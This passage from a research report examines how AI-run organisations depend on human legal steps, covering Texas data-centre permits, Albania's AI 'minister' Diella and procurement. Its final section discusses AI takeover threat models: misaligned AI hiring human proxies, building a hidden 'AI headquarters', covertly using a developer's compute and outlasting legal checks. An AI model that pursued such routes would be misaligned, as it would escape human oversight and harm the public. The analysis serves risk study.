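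Much of that demand will probably never materialise, because developers often apply at several sites and build at one. The commission's chair, Thomas Gleeson, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here" (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). A 2025 state law, Senate Bill 6, requires applicants to disclose duplicate requests, prove that they control their sites, and pay for most of the upgrades they need.

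ERCOT was preparing a study called Batch Zero, which would work out how much power each project in a first group could have. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott sent a letter directing ERCOT and the commission to audit the data centres seeking connection and to connect no new ones until the audit was complete. ERCOT responded by postponing Batch Zero, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026). The legislature did not vote on the pause. Texas governors appoint the utility commissioners, which probably helps explain why a letter was enough.

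ERCOT had already planned to audit some projects, Cobler (2026) reported in The Texas Tribune's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers*. Abbott's order changed the timetable and added requirements. According to *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026), a KUT News story published by KERA News, about 300 large data centres could face delays, but the pause excluded sites that generated their own power and sites of 25 to 75 megawatts. It also did not apply to data centres outside ERCOT's territory, such as those in El Paso.

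CyrusOne is building a 760-megawatt campus beside an existing gas plant at Freestone. The campus did not qualify as self-powered, and it needed the commission's approval because it would take electricity that other customers had been using. The commission agreed in May, on condition that the campus could cut its use or switch to backup power within 30 minutes of a call from ERCOT.

A site with its own new power plant and no grid connection could avoid ERCOT, but a gas-burning plant would need an air permit. On 21 September Abbott told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) to stop issuing permits of any kind for data-centre projects, according to Fox 26 Houston's *Gov. Abbott orders pause for all data centers*. For projects that still needed a state permit, this ended the seven-week-old exemption for self-powered sites.

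The pause gave officials information they had failed to get by asking. Only 28 of 377 companies replied to an earlier state survey on water and power use, according to Jacobs in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*. Once projects had to answer to be connected, 93% of 465 had responded by early November. The questions covered who owned each project and who held "controlling interests" in it. A grid operator can therefore demand the name of whoever controls a project, which a county deeds office would never ask for, but it would still have to check whether the name was genuine.

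Companies were much less willing to make their answers public. ERCOT asked more than 400 projects for permission to publish them, and by 3 December only six had appeared willing, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

TCEQ resumed its normal permit reviews on 16 November, after Abbott's office told the agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information about effects on local communities. Abbott's September letter had set a stricter condition, that ERCOT complete its review, and ERCOT's reports were not due until 10 December. Abbott's office therefore both imposed the pause and decided when its condition was met. The first permit issued afterwards appears to have gone to SpaceX, for a $24 billion data-centre project at Starbase.

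Sid Miller, the state's agriculture commissioner, had dismissed the August order as "all hat and no cattle" and called for laws instead. He was right that regulation by letter is easy to undo. The governor's office ended the pause on environmental permits after eight weeks with just a notice.

Another halt to approvals may follow soon. Abbott lost the 3 November election for governor to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office on 19 January and has promised to halt data-centre approvals until the legislature passes stricter laws. In early December, the grid audit was still unfinished, and ERCOT planned to present it to the commission on 17 December. If grid approvals resumed then, developers would have about a month before Hinojosa could stop them again.

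### Eight months at FERC

FERC regulates transmission in most of the country, but it has little authority over the Texas grid. On 23 October 2025 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, directed it to consider new rules for connecting customers that use more than 20 megawatts. He asked whether a customer that agreed to reduce its use on request could have its connection study finished within 60 days, and whether large customers should pay the full cost of the upgrades they need.

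Wright asked for final action by 30 April 2026. FERC acted on 18 June, just under eight months after his request. It ordered six regional grid operators either to justify their existing terms within 60 days or to propose better ones, but it did not adopt a national rule. According to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*, the orders did not themselves change any operator's terms. Sorg and Paullin (2026) write in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that FERC stopped short of what the administration wanted. Howland (2026) reports in *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* that FERC commissioner David LaCerte said the agency would dictate solutions if the operators failed to find them.

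All six operators have now filed proposals, which differ considerably, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). New England's operator would require customers who want uninterrupted service to bring new power supply. PJM would study power plants and large customers together in a twelve-month cycle. It would also connect some customers early if they could cut their use within five minutes of an instruction. A customer that failed to do so once would lose this service for 120 days, and a second failure would end it permanently. PJM wants several of its changes to start on 16 March 2027, almost seventeen months after Wright's request.

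States also keep some of the power to decide. In October, FERC rejected a PJM plan that would have required large new users to arrange extra power or be the first to lose supply in an emergency. FERC held that PJM had gone too far in telling states and local utilities whom to cut off, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. The economists Jeff Makholm and Laura Olive give another reason to expect little from the proceeding. They consider the grid operators that FERC asked to fix the rules neither independent nor disinterested, according to Mondaq's *“Large Loads”—Meaning Data Centers—Won’t Wait*.

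Presidents can act faster on permits that federal agencies issue. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on data-centre permitting, which covers projects that add more than 100 megawatts of load or commit at least $500 million, among others. He told agencies to exempt more of these projects from environmental review, offer federal land for them, and revise air and water pollution rules that slow them down. But agencies usually have to follow a formal procedure to change their rules. The order also cannot grant a state air permit or require a utility to connect a data centre.

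Abbott was able to close the Texas queue with one letter because a project needs every approval to go ahead. To get data centres approved across the country, federal officials would need the agreement of grid operators, utilities, states and counties, each of which has its own reasons to object.

### xAI's turbines

The International Energy Agency reported in April 2026 that data-centre developers, mainly in the United States, were planning many on-site gas plants because grid connections were slow, according to Quartz (2026). xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had turned to on-site gas power two years earlier in Memphis, Tennessee.

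xAI started running its Colossus data centre there in the summer of 2024. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power company that supplies the city's utility, did not approve 150 megawatts for it until November. In the meantime, xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. By the spring of 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center, a non-profit law firm, had counted 35 of them in aerial photographs. It put their combined capacity at about 420 megawatts, nearly three times what the authority had approved.

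The turbines let xAI start before the utility was ready, but they also meant dealing with air regulators. The county health department said that turbines on site for less than a year did not need a permit, and xAI said its temporary units complied with the law. The law center replied that the Clean Air Act contains no such exemption for turbines of this size. It also pointed out that the exhaust was reaching mostly Black neighbourhoods that already had bad air.

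In June 2025 the law center gave notice that it would sue on behalf of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation. On 2 July the county issued a permit for 15 turbines, with a combined capacity of 247 megawatts, to run until January 2027. By then a new substation was already supplying 150 megawatts from the grid.

xAI did much the same a few miles away in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a second data centre. Mississippi's environmental regulator also treated trailer-mounted turbines as temporary, which exempted them for up to twelve months. The law center argued that a federal rule issued in January 2026 confirmed that they needed permits. In March the state's permit board approved 41 turbines for the site. The NAACP sued in federal court the following month over 27 turbines that it said xAI had run without a permit. No final judgment in that case is known.

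If the NAACP wins, the court could fine xAI and order it to shut down unlawful turbines, but it could not undo the computing those turbines had already powered. A misaligned AI might consider a year of electricity well worth a fine, especially if a human proxy had to pay it.

Few newcomers could copy xAI quickly, though. Large turbines take two to four years to arrive, according to Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up*, and smaller gas engines take one to three. xAI had the money and contacts to rent mobile units while they were still available. A self-powered site also needs a gas pipeline with spare capacity, and the pipeline company can refuse to supply the site.

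### Software in the permit office

The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) used an automated electronic filing system to issue some construction permits. In September, the governor told officials to withhold permits for data-centre projects, but the system kept issuing them. Two advocacy groups, Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance, noticed in October. TCEQ suspended the permits, shut down the whole filing system and required applicants to submit paper documents for staff to review, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, a reprint of a Texas Tribune story.

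The software was ordinary automation rather than AI, but the case shows that an office can delegate routine approvals so completely that its staff may not notice when the approvals should have stopped. TCEQ could bring back human review within weeks because it still had people who could read an application. It also had to close the system to everyone, apparently including builders whose projects were unrelated to data centres.

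Los Angeles has used AI more cautiously. After the fires of January 2025, the city and county adopted eCheck, a program from the Australian company Archistar that uses AI to compare building plans with local codes. It looks for the kind of error that a Stockholm police officer found in Mona's sketch, and homeowners can correct mistakes before they apply. Officials still review the plans and issue the permit.

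Grid studies may benefit more, because much of the work is calculation. MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest, tested a program called SUGAR on the first phase of a study of new power plants. It took about ten days to produce results similar to those that had taken engineers nearly two years. SUGAR is specialised engineering software rather than a language model, and MISO remains responsible for the results. According to National Law Review, FERC believes grid operators could complete studies of large customers in 60 to 90 days, and results like MISO's make that look realistic.

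A faster grid study still needs accurate data, and the parties still have to accept its conclusions. If it shows that a data centre needs a $50 million substation, the developer may dispute the assumptions, and a regulator may have to settle the argument. Grid operators also need to know which projects are real before they can model them. PNNL, a US national laboratory, says there is no standard approach to managing queues of large customers. Software could help spot duplicate applications, but making developers withdraw them takes a rule such as the one in Senate Bill 6.

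### If every consent were waived tomorrow

If Congress, the states, the utilities and the grid operators all waived their approval requirements, a finished data centre with its transformer installed, beside a power line with spare capacity, could have power within days. Other projects would still have to wait for equipment.

How much time the waiver saved would depend on whether developers had been waiting for approval before ordering equipment. For a developer that orders nothing until it has approval, the total wait is the approval time plus the time for equipment and construction. For one that orders everything on the first day, it is the longer of the two. If approvals take two years and equipment and construction take three, the waiver would cut the first developer's wait from five years to three, but the second would wait three years with or without it.

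Many developers already risk ordering early. Chevron ordered seven large gas turbines about two years before signing the contract with Microsoft that the turbines will serve. Companies that order early would gain less from a waiver than the four-year average wait suggests.

Some apparent physical limits on grid connections are decisions about risk. Engineers often refuse a connection because of the few hours a year when demand peaks or a line fails, though the grid may have room at other times. SPP already offers large customers interruptible service for up to seven years while they wait for upgrades. Officials could connect many more data centres on these terms. If they also waived the connection studies, nobody would know which lines were about to overload, and the first sign might be a blackout that shut down the data centre and its neighbours.

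Building and running data centres would also still need people. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, lists shortages of skilled labour and equipment among the threats to current projects. Running a site takes fewer workers than building it. Oracle has promised 1,000 long-term jobs at the huge AI campus in Abilene, Texas, while The Texas Tribune put the number needed to run it at about 100, according to Kern.

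With a waiver, AI systems would still depend physically on those 100 people and on the crews who repair the power lines. Utility engineers could still use the grid's switches to cut power to any data centre connected to it.

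## Public procurement and Albania's AI minister

When a government wants to buy something, such as a road or laptops, it usually has to hold a public tender, in which companies compete for the contract under published rules. Those rules require people at many steps, and people can take bribes. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister who would end this bribery.

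### The people in a tender

Suppose a town needs ten school buses. One official writes the specification, including details such as the number of seats, and another works out the most the town can pay. Once the bids are in, a committee rejects those that break the rules and scores the rest. Someone with authority to spend the town's money awards the contract and signs it. Years later, an auditor may ask any of these people to explain what they did.

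The bus companies also need people. Each company registers on the tender website and declares that it has paid its taxes and is not bankrupt. European Union rules also exclude a company if one of its directors has a conviction for corruption or fraud. Someone with authority to bind the company signs the bid and may face prosecution if the declarations are false. An AI manager, which Delaware's bill would allow, could not trigger the exclusion for convictions, because no court can convict a program.

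Signing the award takes a minute, but it commits the town to pay. The early steps can decide who wins. If the specification asks for an engine that only one manufacturer makes, that company will win even if the committee scores every bid honestly.

### A minister missing from the cabinet list

Diella, whose name means "sun", first appeared in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. The Albanian government created it with Microsoft, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault (2025). Staff at AKSHI, the state agency that runs the government's digital systems, worked on it. A month after Diella was announced as minister, DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reported that the government had released no details about its training data, code or human supervision.

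Rama originally promised that Diella would manage and award all public tenders, according to Periskopi's *“Reuters” writes for Edi Rama's special minister*, which relays a Reuters report.

The legal documents were much more modest. Article 2 of a presidential decree of 12 September 2025, which AI World quotes in English, makes the prime minister responsible for "the establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister. The president's office said the decree appointed only the prime minister, according to Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the ‘Virtual Minister’ Be Carried Out?*. Three days after the decree, President Bajram Begaj approved a cabinet of 16 that did not include Diella. When journalists asked him whether the arrangement violated the constitution, he did not call Diella's role a ministerial post, CP24 (2025) reports.

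Rama therefore holds any legal authority that comes with the title, much as Andon Labs held the lease and permits for Mona's café. AlgorithmWatch concluded after two weeks, in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, that Diella was "not really part of the government".

### The constitutional dispute

DW reports that Article 100 of Albania's constitution requires every member of the Council of Ministers to be a natural person who can deliberate, vote and bear responsibility. The legal expert Sokol Hazizaj told DW that an AI minister has no basis in the constitution, because citizens cannot hold an algorithm to account as they can a minister. Article 103 also seems to count against an AI minister, since it opens the post to anyone eligible to sit in parliament, and software cannot stand for election. Gazmend Bardhi of the opposition Democratic Party dismissed the appointment as the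 prime minister's "buffoonery", according to India TV.

The government replied on 18 September, when Rama gave Diella the floor in parliament and the avatar, a figure in traditional dress, delivered a speech on the chamber's screens. *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini, 2025) quotes the speech's argument that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood". But Hazizaj's objection was about responsibility, and an AI system cannot resign in disgrace or go to prison.

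The decree avoids most of this dispute because it does not appoint Diella to any post. Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama’s new cabinet and virtual minister* reports another opposition complaint, which the decree leaves unresolved, about the prime minister's direct responsibility for the system. If Diella ever ran tenders, the head of the government would control the software that chose the government's contractors.

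A lawsuit offers early evidence that the government answers for Diella in practice. In *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, Shehu (2026) reports that the actor Anila Bisha is suing the government. She says officials used her face and voice for the avatar without her consent. Diella could not be the defendant because it is not a legal person.

### Fourteen months without a tender

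Rama later described a much smaller role for Diella. "Diella does not make decisions — we decide for her!" he said at the launch of a platform for start-ups, according to Euronews Albania's *Rama Clarifies the Role of Virtual Minister Diella*. In October 2025 he also announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 digital children, meaning AI assistants for the 83 Socialist members of parliament.

The procurement system took longer. By about June 2026 the government still had to recruit specialists for the project, according to Scan TV's *Procurement with AI, the government launches the project for the new system*. Reports then conflicted on when the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, planned to bring AI into procurement. Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, a government notice from around September, gives her target as the autumn of the following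 year. An Abc News headline of 7 October, *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*, reports that she promised it within the current autumn.

The later date looks more realistic. On 17 November 2026, Rama said the government was ready to start building the new electronic procurement system, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. Diella was "being prepared" to help with specifications, price ceilings and the evaluation of bids. The agency's summary adds that humans will continue to make the decisions.

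Diella described its work in a video at the same event. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports more than three million interactions with users and more than 160,000 documents issued with an electronic seal. These were all services to citizens, and the video presented procurement as a task still ahead. Diella does not appear to have decided any tenders in its first fourteen months as a minister.

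The sealed documents do have some value, though, because a citizen can get an official certificate online at any hour without waiting for a clerk. Diella was already helping people obtain documents as a virtual assistant before it had the title of minister.

Rama promised companies a virtual file drawn from more than 40 public registers, so they would no longer have to collect paperwork for bids. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reports that AI would also analyse risk and prepare tender documents. A company would presumably still need a person to sign its bid.

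Rama also announced a second AI system, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella. According to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he said people would be able to check the process by hand and that it would not be "closed off on Diella's screen", contrary to what the government had first said. The government thus put human checking back into its plans before any software had replaced it.

### The agency that built it

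In December 2025 Albania's anti-corruption prosecutors placed the director of AKSHI, an agency under the prime minister's authority, and her deputy under house arrest. Tirana Times (2025) reports that eight people faced restrictions, and that prosecutors suspect the two officials of belonging to a criminal group that rigged the agency's tenders. The investigation covered 12 tenders, according to Albanian Daily News' *SPAK Place AKSHI Director Under House Arrest*. Charter97's *In Albania, The Creators Of The First Anti-corruption AI Minister*, citing the Washington Post, puts the value of the affected procurement at about €7.4 million.

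The case is embarrassing for Rama, and it shows which kinds of fraud an AI evaluator would miss. A witness told prosecutors that one man supplied the names of the companies to invite, according to Vox News' *Emirton Suli's testimony in SPAK*. The witness said the replies arrived together in one envelope in 99% of cases, and suspected that a single company had written them all. If so, the winner was settled before anyone scored a bid, and a program that picked the cheapest of three tidy offers would have approved the result.

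Software could look for signs of fake competition, such as identical wording in rival bids. It would need data on how officials chose the bidders, and someone would have to act on its warnings. It could do little about the threats and violence that prosecutors also allege. According to Tirana Times, businesses that challenged tenders were allegedly forced to withdraw their complaints.

When Rama presented the new system in November, he defended Albanian procurement in general. He compared a flawed tender to a failed operation, which makes the news while 60,000 successful ones a year do not. He said that tenders without competition had fallen from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4%, and that 23% of contracts had only one bidder, compared with 32.3% in the EU. At an earlier press conference, he had said that Albanian tenders attract an average of 3.7 bidders, compared with 3.2 in the EU.

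These figures aren't evidence against the allegations, because fake bids would improve them. A tender with three bids from one envelope would count as having three bidders. Rama had better evidence in a review by SIGMA, an outside body that assesses public administration for the European Commission. SIGMA gave Albanian procurement 81 points out of 100, the highest score in the region.

### Decisions that German law leaves to software

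The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems, but it does not require an official to sign off on each result. Since 2017, Germany has allowed some official decisions with no human involvement. DW overstated the law when it wrote that in the EU a human must review and sign off every algorithm that influences public administration.

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act lets an authority issue an administrative act, a binding official decision in an individual case, entirely by automatic means if a legal provision specifically permits it. The authority must also have no discretion to choose between lawful outcomes and no room for its own judgment about whether the legal conditions are met.

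Suppose a town must give a parking permit to anyone who lives on a street, has a car registered there and pays €30. A program could check those facts and issue the permit if a law or regulation authorised it. If the town may refuse permits when parking is scarce, somebody has to weigh one resident's need against another's, so section 35a does not allow a program to make the decision.

As a safeguard for unusual cases, the Act requires an authority that uses automation to consider relevant facts a person has stated, even if the program would not have picked them up. Germany's tax code similarly lets a tax office assess a return automatically unless there is a reason for an official to look at it. A taxpayer who disagrees with the result challenges the tax office, which remains responsible for the assessment.

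Section 35a would not normally govern a German tender, because awarding the contract usually means accepting an offer under private law. Its test is still a useful guide to what a state could automate. Choosing the cheapest of several buses that meet a fixed list of requirements takes little judgment, and EU procurement rules already allow electronic auctions in which software ranks the bids. Deciding which bus design is best for disabled children takes much more judgment.

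The limit is also easier to move than it looks, because the people who write the rules decide how much judgment those rules require. A ministry could replace "suitable for disabled children" with 20 points for a ramp and 10 for each wheelchair space. The program could then score the buses, but it would miss a ramp that was too steep unless the formula included the slope.

### Software that already buys

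Private companies are freer to let software negotiate. In 2021 Walmart tried this in Canada with a chatbot from the start-up Pactum, mostly to buy goods and services for its own use rather than for resale. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, a 2022 article in Harvard Business Review written partly by Walmart managers, reports that the chatbot reached agreement with 64% of 89 suppliers. The negotiations took 11 days on average and saved 1.5% of the spending involved. Walmart then extended the system to other countries, and by 2023 it reported agreements with 68% of suppliers and savings of about 3%.

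Those results are outdated, because the chatbot followed fairly narrow scripts and today's language models can handle a much freer conversation. Walmart's managers had decided in advance which terms the chatbot could offer, and it could commit the company only within those limits. A better chatbot would not by itself widen the limits, although good results might persuade the managers to do so.

Kosovo has automated a control on government spending without making the software a minister. When an official prepares a tender, the procurement system checks the treasury's records for available money. When the official publishes the tender, the system reserves the funds so that nobody can spend them on something else. Albeu's *Kosovo prepares to modernize public procurement* reports that public bodies signed 30 to 35% fewer contracts in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier. The head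 of the procurement regulator linked the drop to the new checks, though other causes, such as a late budget, could also have reduced the number. Still, stopping officials from promising money the state lacks has more effect on spending than anything Diella is known to have done.

### How to tell whether authority has moved

If Albania really delegated procurement to Diella, some contracts would bind the state even though no official had countersigned the award. Albania would also need a rule on who is responsible for errors. A company whose valid bid the software had rejected would need to know whom to sue and whether it had to prove that a person was at fault.

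A countersignature does not prove that a human made the decision, as the American foreclosure affidavits showed. If officials approved 10,000 of Diella's recommendations in a year and rejected none, that could mean either that the recommendations were excellent or that nobody was reading them. An auditor could find out by inserting some bad recommendations and counting how many the officials caught. If they caught almost none, the software would in practice be making the decisions, although the officials would still be legally responsible for them.

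In Albania, making Diella a full minister may be harder than letting software award public contracts. The appointment would probably require a constitutional amendment, which needs two-thirds of parliament's 140 members, or 94 votes, and the Socialists won 83 seats. Letting software award contracts might need only a change to the procurement law, which the Socialists could pass alone. In November 2026 the government approved a bill to amend that law, though the bill's stated purpose was to complete Albania's alignment with EU rules. A later parliament could give the decisions back to officials just as easily, if the state still employed enough people who knew how to run a tender.

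## How abruptly institutional dependence could end, and what that means for AI takeover

In Albania, changing the procurement law may be easier than building the software. Elsewhere, changing the law has been the slow part. The table compares how quickly people removed, or propose to remove, a human step in the earlier cases, and what would still hold back an AI-run organisation afterwards.

| Touchpoint | What the human contributes | Who can remove it | Time taken or proposed | Reversibility | Physical constraint left behind |
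|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankID login, Sweden | A verified identity | Each office for its own service; the issuing banks for the ID itself | No removal proposed | Easy for one website | Making coffee, receiving deliveries, clearing snow |
| Meeting a notary in person, New York | An identity check and a judgment that the signer is willing | The governor in an emergency; otherwise the legislature | 12 days from the emergency declaration | The waiver lapsed in 2021; a permanent law followed in 2023 | Almost none |
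| Doctor's approval of renewals, Utah | Medical judgment, liability and a name | The state's AI office and licensing division | About 15 months to an agreement; doctors still approved every renewal ten months after the first | Officials can cancel at any time, if enough doctors remain | Making and delivering drugs, examining patients |
| Human manager of a company, Delaware | Decisions and personal accountability | The legislature, by three-fifths of each house | A 30-month trial, if the bill passes | The Act would expire; officials could suspend a company at once | Whatever labour the business needs |
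| Reporting a company's owners to the US Treasury | A name that investigators can trace | The Treasury, by rule | 19 days from announcement to rule | A new rule could restore it, but the records would need rebuilding | None |
| County filing when a mortgage changes hands | A public record and an authorised signature | Lenders, by private contract | Little more than a decade to reach half the market | Courts and regulators restored part of it over several years | Maintaining and guarding the building |
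| Verified director, United Kingdom | A real person's identity | Parliament; a willing proxy can also satisfy it | The check took three years to introduce | A new law could restore it | None |
| Grid connection and permits, United States | Consent and engineering judgment | Utilities, grid operators, states and counties | Almost 17 months from federal request to PJM's proposed start | A governor's letter can stop approvals | Transformers, power lines, builders and repair crews |
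| Award of public contracts, Albania | A decision and someone to answer for it | Parliament, probably by ordinary law | No award by software in 14 months | Easy in law, if trained officials remain | Building the roads and delivering the goods |

The times are only roughly comparable, because some are for a single order and others are for the spread of a practice. In the two quickest removals, in New York and at the Treasury, one executive authority could act alone, and nobody had to show that software could replace a skilled person. Utah needed evidence about medical judgment, while the grid needs agreement from many organisations and then electrical transformers.

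### Separate repeals and a single statute

How suddenly human steps could disappear depends on whether they would disappear together. Suppose an AI-run business needs people for five legal steps, and each step has a 20% chance every year of abolition, independently of the others. These numbers are invented, and no good data exist to replace them. The chance that one particular step survives five years is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that it has gone is about 67%. The chance that all five have gone is

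(1 − 0.8⁵)⁵ ≈ 0.14,

or about 14%.

Now suppose a single statute contains all five requirements, and the legislature has the same 20% chance each year of repealing it. The chance that all five are gone within five years rises to about 67%, and the average wait until they are all gone falls from nearly eleven years to five.

The single statute also gives much less warning. The chance of losing all five steps in the first year is one in five with one statute, compared with 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000, with separate repeals. If the steps went one at a time, people would probably have several chances to notice the pattern and argue about the remaining steps.

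New York's notary order and the Treasury's exemption resemble the single statute, because the order covered every notarial act in the state and the exemption covered every company formed in the United States. Argentina's companies bill would work similarly, and would also stop registries from adding their own conditions. Property title and grid connections are closer to the independent case, since courts in Florida and Maine reached different conclusions about MERS, and a grid waiver from one state does not bind a utility in another. Utah falls in between, because each agreement covers one company but the same office can waive rules in many fields.

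Decisions that are separate in law can still have a common cause. Several governors waived the notary rule within about a week of one another because they faced the same pandemic. Competition can also lead separate decision-makers to the same choice, though more slowly. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close human oversight to lose ground to firms that hand more decisions to AI, and states to face the same pressure from rival states.

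Even an unlikely common cause can matter. If the five otherwise independent steps also face a 5% chance each year of an emergency that leads governments to abolish them all, the chance of losing all five within five years rises from 14% to about 33%.

These calculations assume that the business needs every step. A business that can pay its suppliers from a crypto wallet may not need to pass a bank's identity check, even if banks still require one.

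### Slow institutions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that institutions will keep the effects of AI gradual. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and the long process of organisations learning to use those products. Electricity took decades to raise productivity much, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work around it.

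They expect change to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether they will commit a crime. Most used simple, decades-old statistical methods. More complicated models can fail in ways testers don't foresee. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in use.

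Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to misaligned AI. A system has to perform well on less important decisions before a company lets it make important ones. Even then, they argue, financial controls and safety regulations would provide several layers of protection.

Utah's slow trial of AI prescribing fits this account well. But the account is about how long people take to learn to use a technology safely, which is a poor guide to how long a legal requirement will last once someone in authority wants to remove it. For example, the Treasury needed no such learning before it exempted American companies from its register.

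Bad behaviour does not always lead to a shutdown either. Andon Labs kept Mona running after the impersonations, but its café was an experiment, and a bank might have been less tolerant.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts very rapid AI progress, disputes the account of slow adoption. It argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption and that Narayanan and Kapoor look mainly at the most cautious. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their hospitals having decided to adopt it.

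That figure doesn't show how much the doctors relied on the answers, but it suggests how software could take over the judgment behind a signature while a human still signs. A doctor who copies a chatbot's recommendation onto a prescription still meets the legal requirement for a human prescriber. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warn that a person who must approve every action by an AI system tends to become a rubber stamp, and they prefer audits, monitoring and strict limits on what a system can access.

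Their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also concedes that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology before using it to cause harm. The essay is referring to human attackers, but the same would be true of a misaligned AI, which would not need a hospital board's approval to hire a proxy.

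The later essay also criticises controlling access to dangerous AI as a way to keep it out of the wrong hands, because this relies on a single chokepoint. It favours spreading defences across society instead. The arithmetic of the five steps supports that preference, provided that the defences are separate and one order cannot remove them all.

Their first essay leaves out military AI, which they say needs its own analysis. That is a large omission for anyone applying their conclusions to an AI takeover, since armed force could determine whether the other controls still matter.

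### Money and human helpers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky assumes that AI systems with roughly human skills are trying to overthrow humanity, and asks whether they could succeed. He estimates that the computers used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. The copies could earn money, for example by trading in financial markets, and use it to run more copies.

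Karnofsky doesn't think a lack of legal status would stop AI systems from obtaining servers and property. They could recruit people through deception, threats or sincere promises of better treatment later, and have those people do the renting and buying. He calls a site obtained this way an "AI headquarters". It would officially belong to a human, so the authorities might find it hard to recognise. In a footnote he adds that an AI system could also sign an agreement digitally and send the money itself, if somebody was willing to deal with it.

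The North Korean workers found American helpers, so the recruiting looks realistic. But until the AI systems could defend the building, its legal owner could betray them, as any other proxy could.

A headquarters might not need to be very large. Karnofsky assumes that each AI copy needs 10¹⁴ calculations a second. Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ and uses 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. A 25-megawatt site could then power about 17,000 chips, enough to run about 170,000 copies. Chips rarely reach full speed in practice, so a third of that number might be more realistic. Either number would match the workforce of a large company, on a site small enough to escape the pause that Texas imposed on grid connections in August 2026. However, Karnofsky's figure per copy comes from an older forecast and could be far off.

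Buying the chips would be harder to hide. At $30,000 each they would cost about $500 million, and a bank or chip maker would probably want to know who was spending that much. The legal steps seem most likely to expose a misaligned AI at this stage, when it needs more than a few rented servers but cannot yet make its own hardware. It could avoid the purchase by secretly using computers that its developer already owns. Karnofsky also considers this possibility, describing AI systems that appear to work for the company while pursuing their own plans. No bank or land registry would be involved, so the company would have to detect them itself.

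### Institutions that need people

Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower loss of control that could happen without any AI system planning it. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also because institutions need them. A state that depends on taxes from skilled workers has a reason to educate its citizens, and one that depends on soldiers has to worry about what they will refuse to do. The paper compares a future AI-powered state to countries funded by oil revenue, whose governments can give their citizens less attention.

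A legal requirement for a human signature gives the signer this influence only if a refusal would harm the institution. Utah's medical licensing board could not stop the Doctronic pilot because the state did not need its consent. But the state would have to negotiate if the engineers who repair Utah's power lines walked out.

AI systems' dependence on humans for legal steps is therefore weaker than their dependence on human labour, because whoever made a rule can usually change it. The rules that keep people in charge may also not last, since governments would have less reason to preserve them if they stopped needing people's work and taxes. The formal steps could still survive. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which politicians still pass the laws, but rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass and how to interpret existing ones.

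They suggest some legal limits, including mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and restrictions on AI ownership of assets, but they expect little from these measures and call them mostly "stopgaps". The more a limit costs, the more people gain by getting around it, and a country that keeps the limit may fall behind one that does not. Even a small cost can prompt a workaround, as when lenders built MERS to avoid ordinary county filings.

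Similar reasoning appears in work on AI-enabled coups, in which a small group of people uses AI to seize power. Anyone trying to take over a country normally needs soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems could do those jobs, a coup would need the cooperation of far fewer people.

Legal steps offer some protection here because they spread the power to refuse among more people, as they do with grid connections. But a group that already holds high office can use it to remove those steps, for example through an emergency order that lifts a restriction as easily as Governor Abbott's letter imposed one.

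People plotting a coup would not need false names, since they could sign for themselves. A rule that requires a human to sign would therefore do little to stop them. Requiring the consent of many people who don't owe their jobs to the plotters would help more. It would also hinder a misaligned AI that worked through a political leader, perhaps one who believed he was using the AI.

### Legal rights as a reason for peace

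Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AI systems should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue people who harm them, which they think would make humans safer. Their proposal would give up some of the human steps that this report has so far treated as worth preserving.

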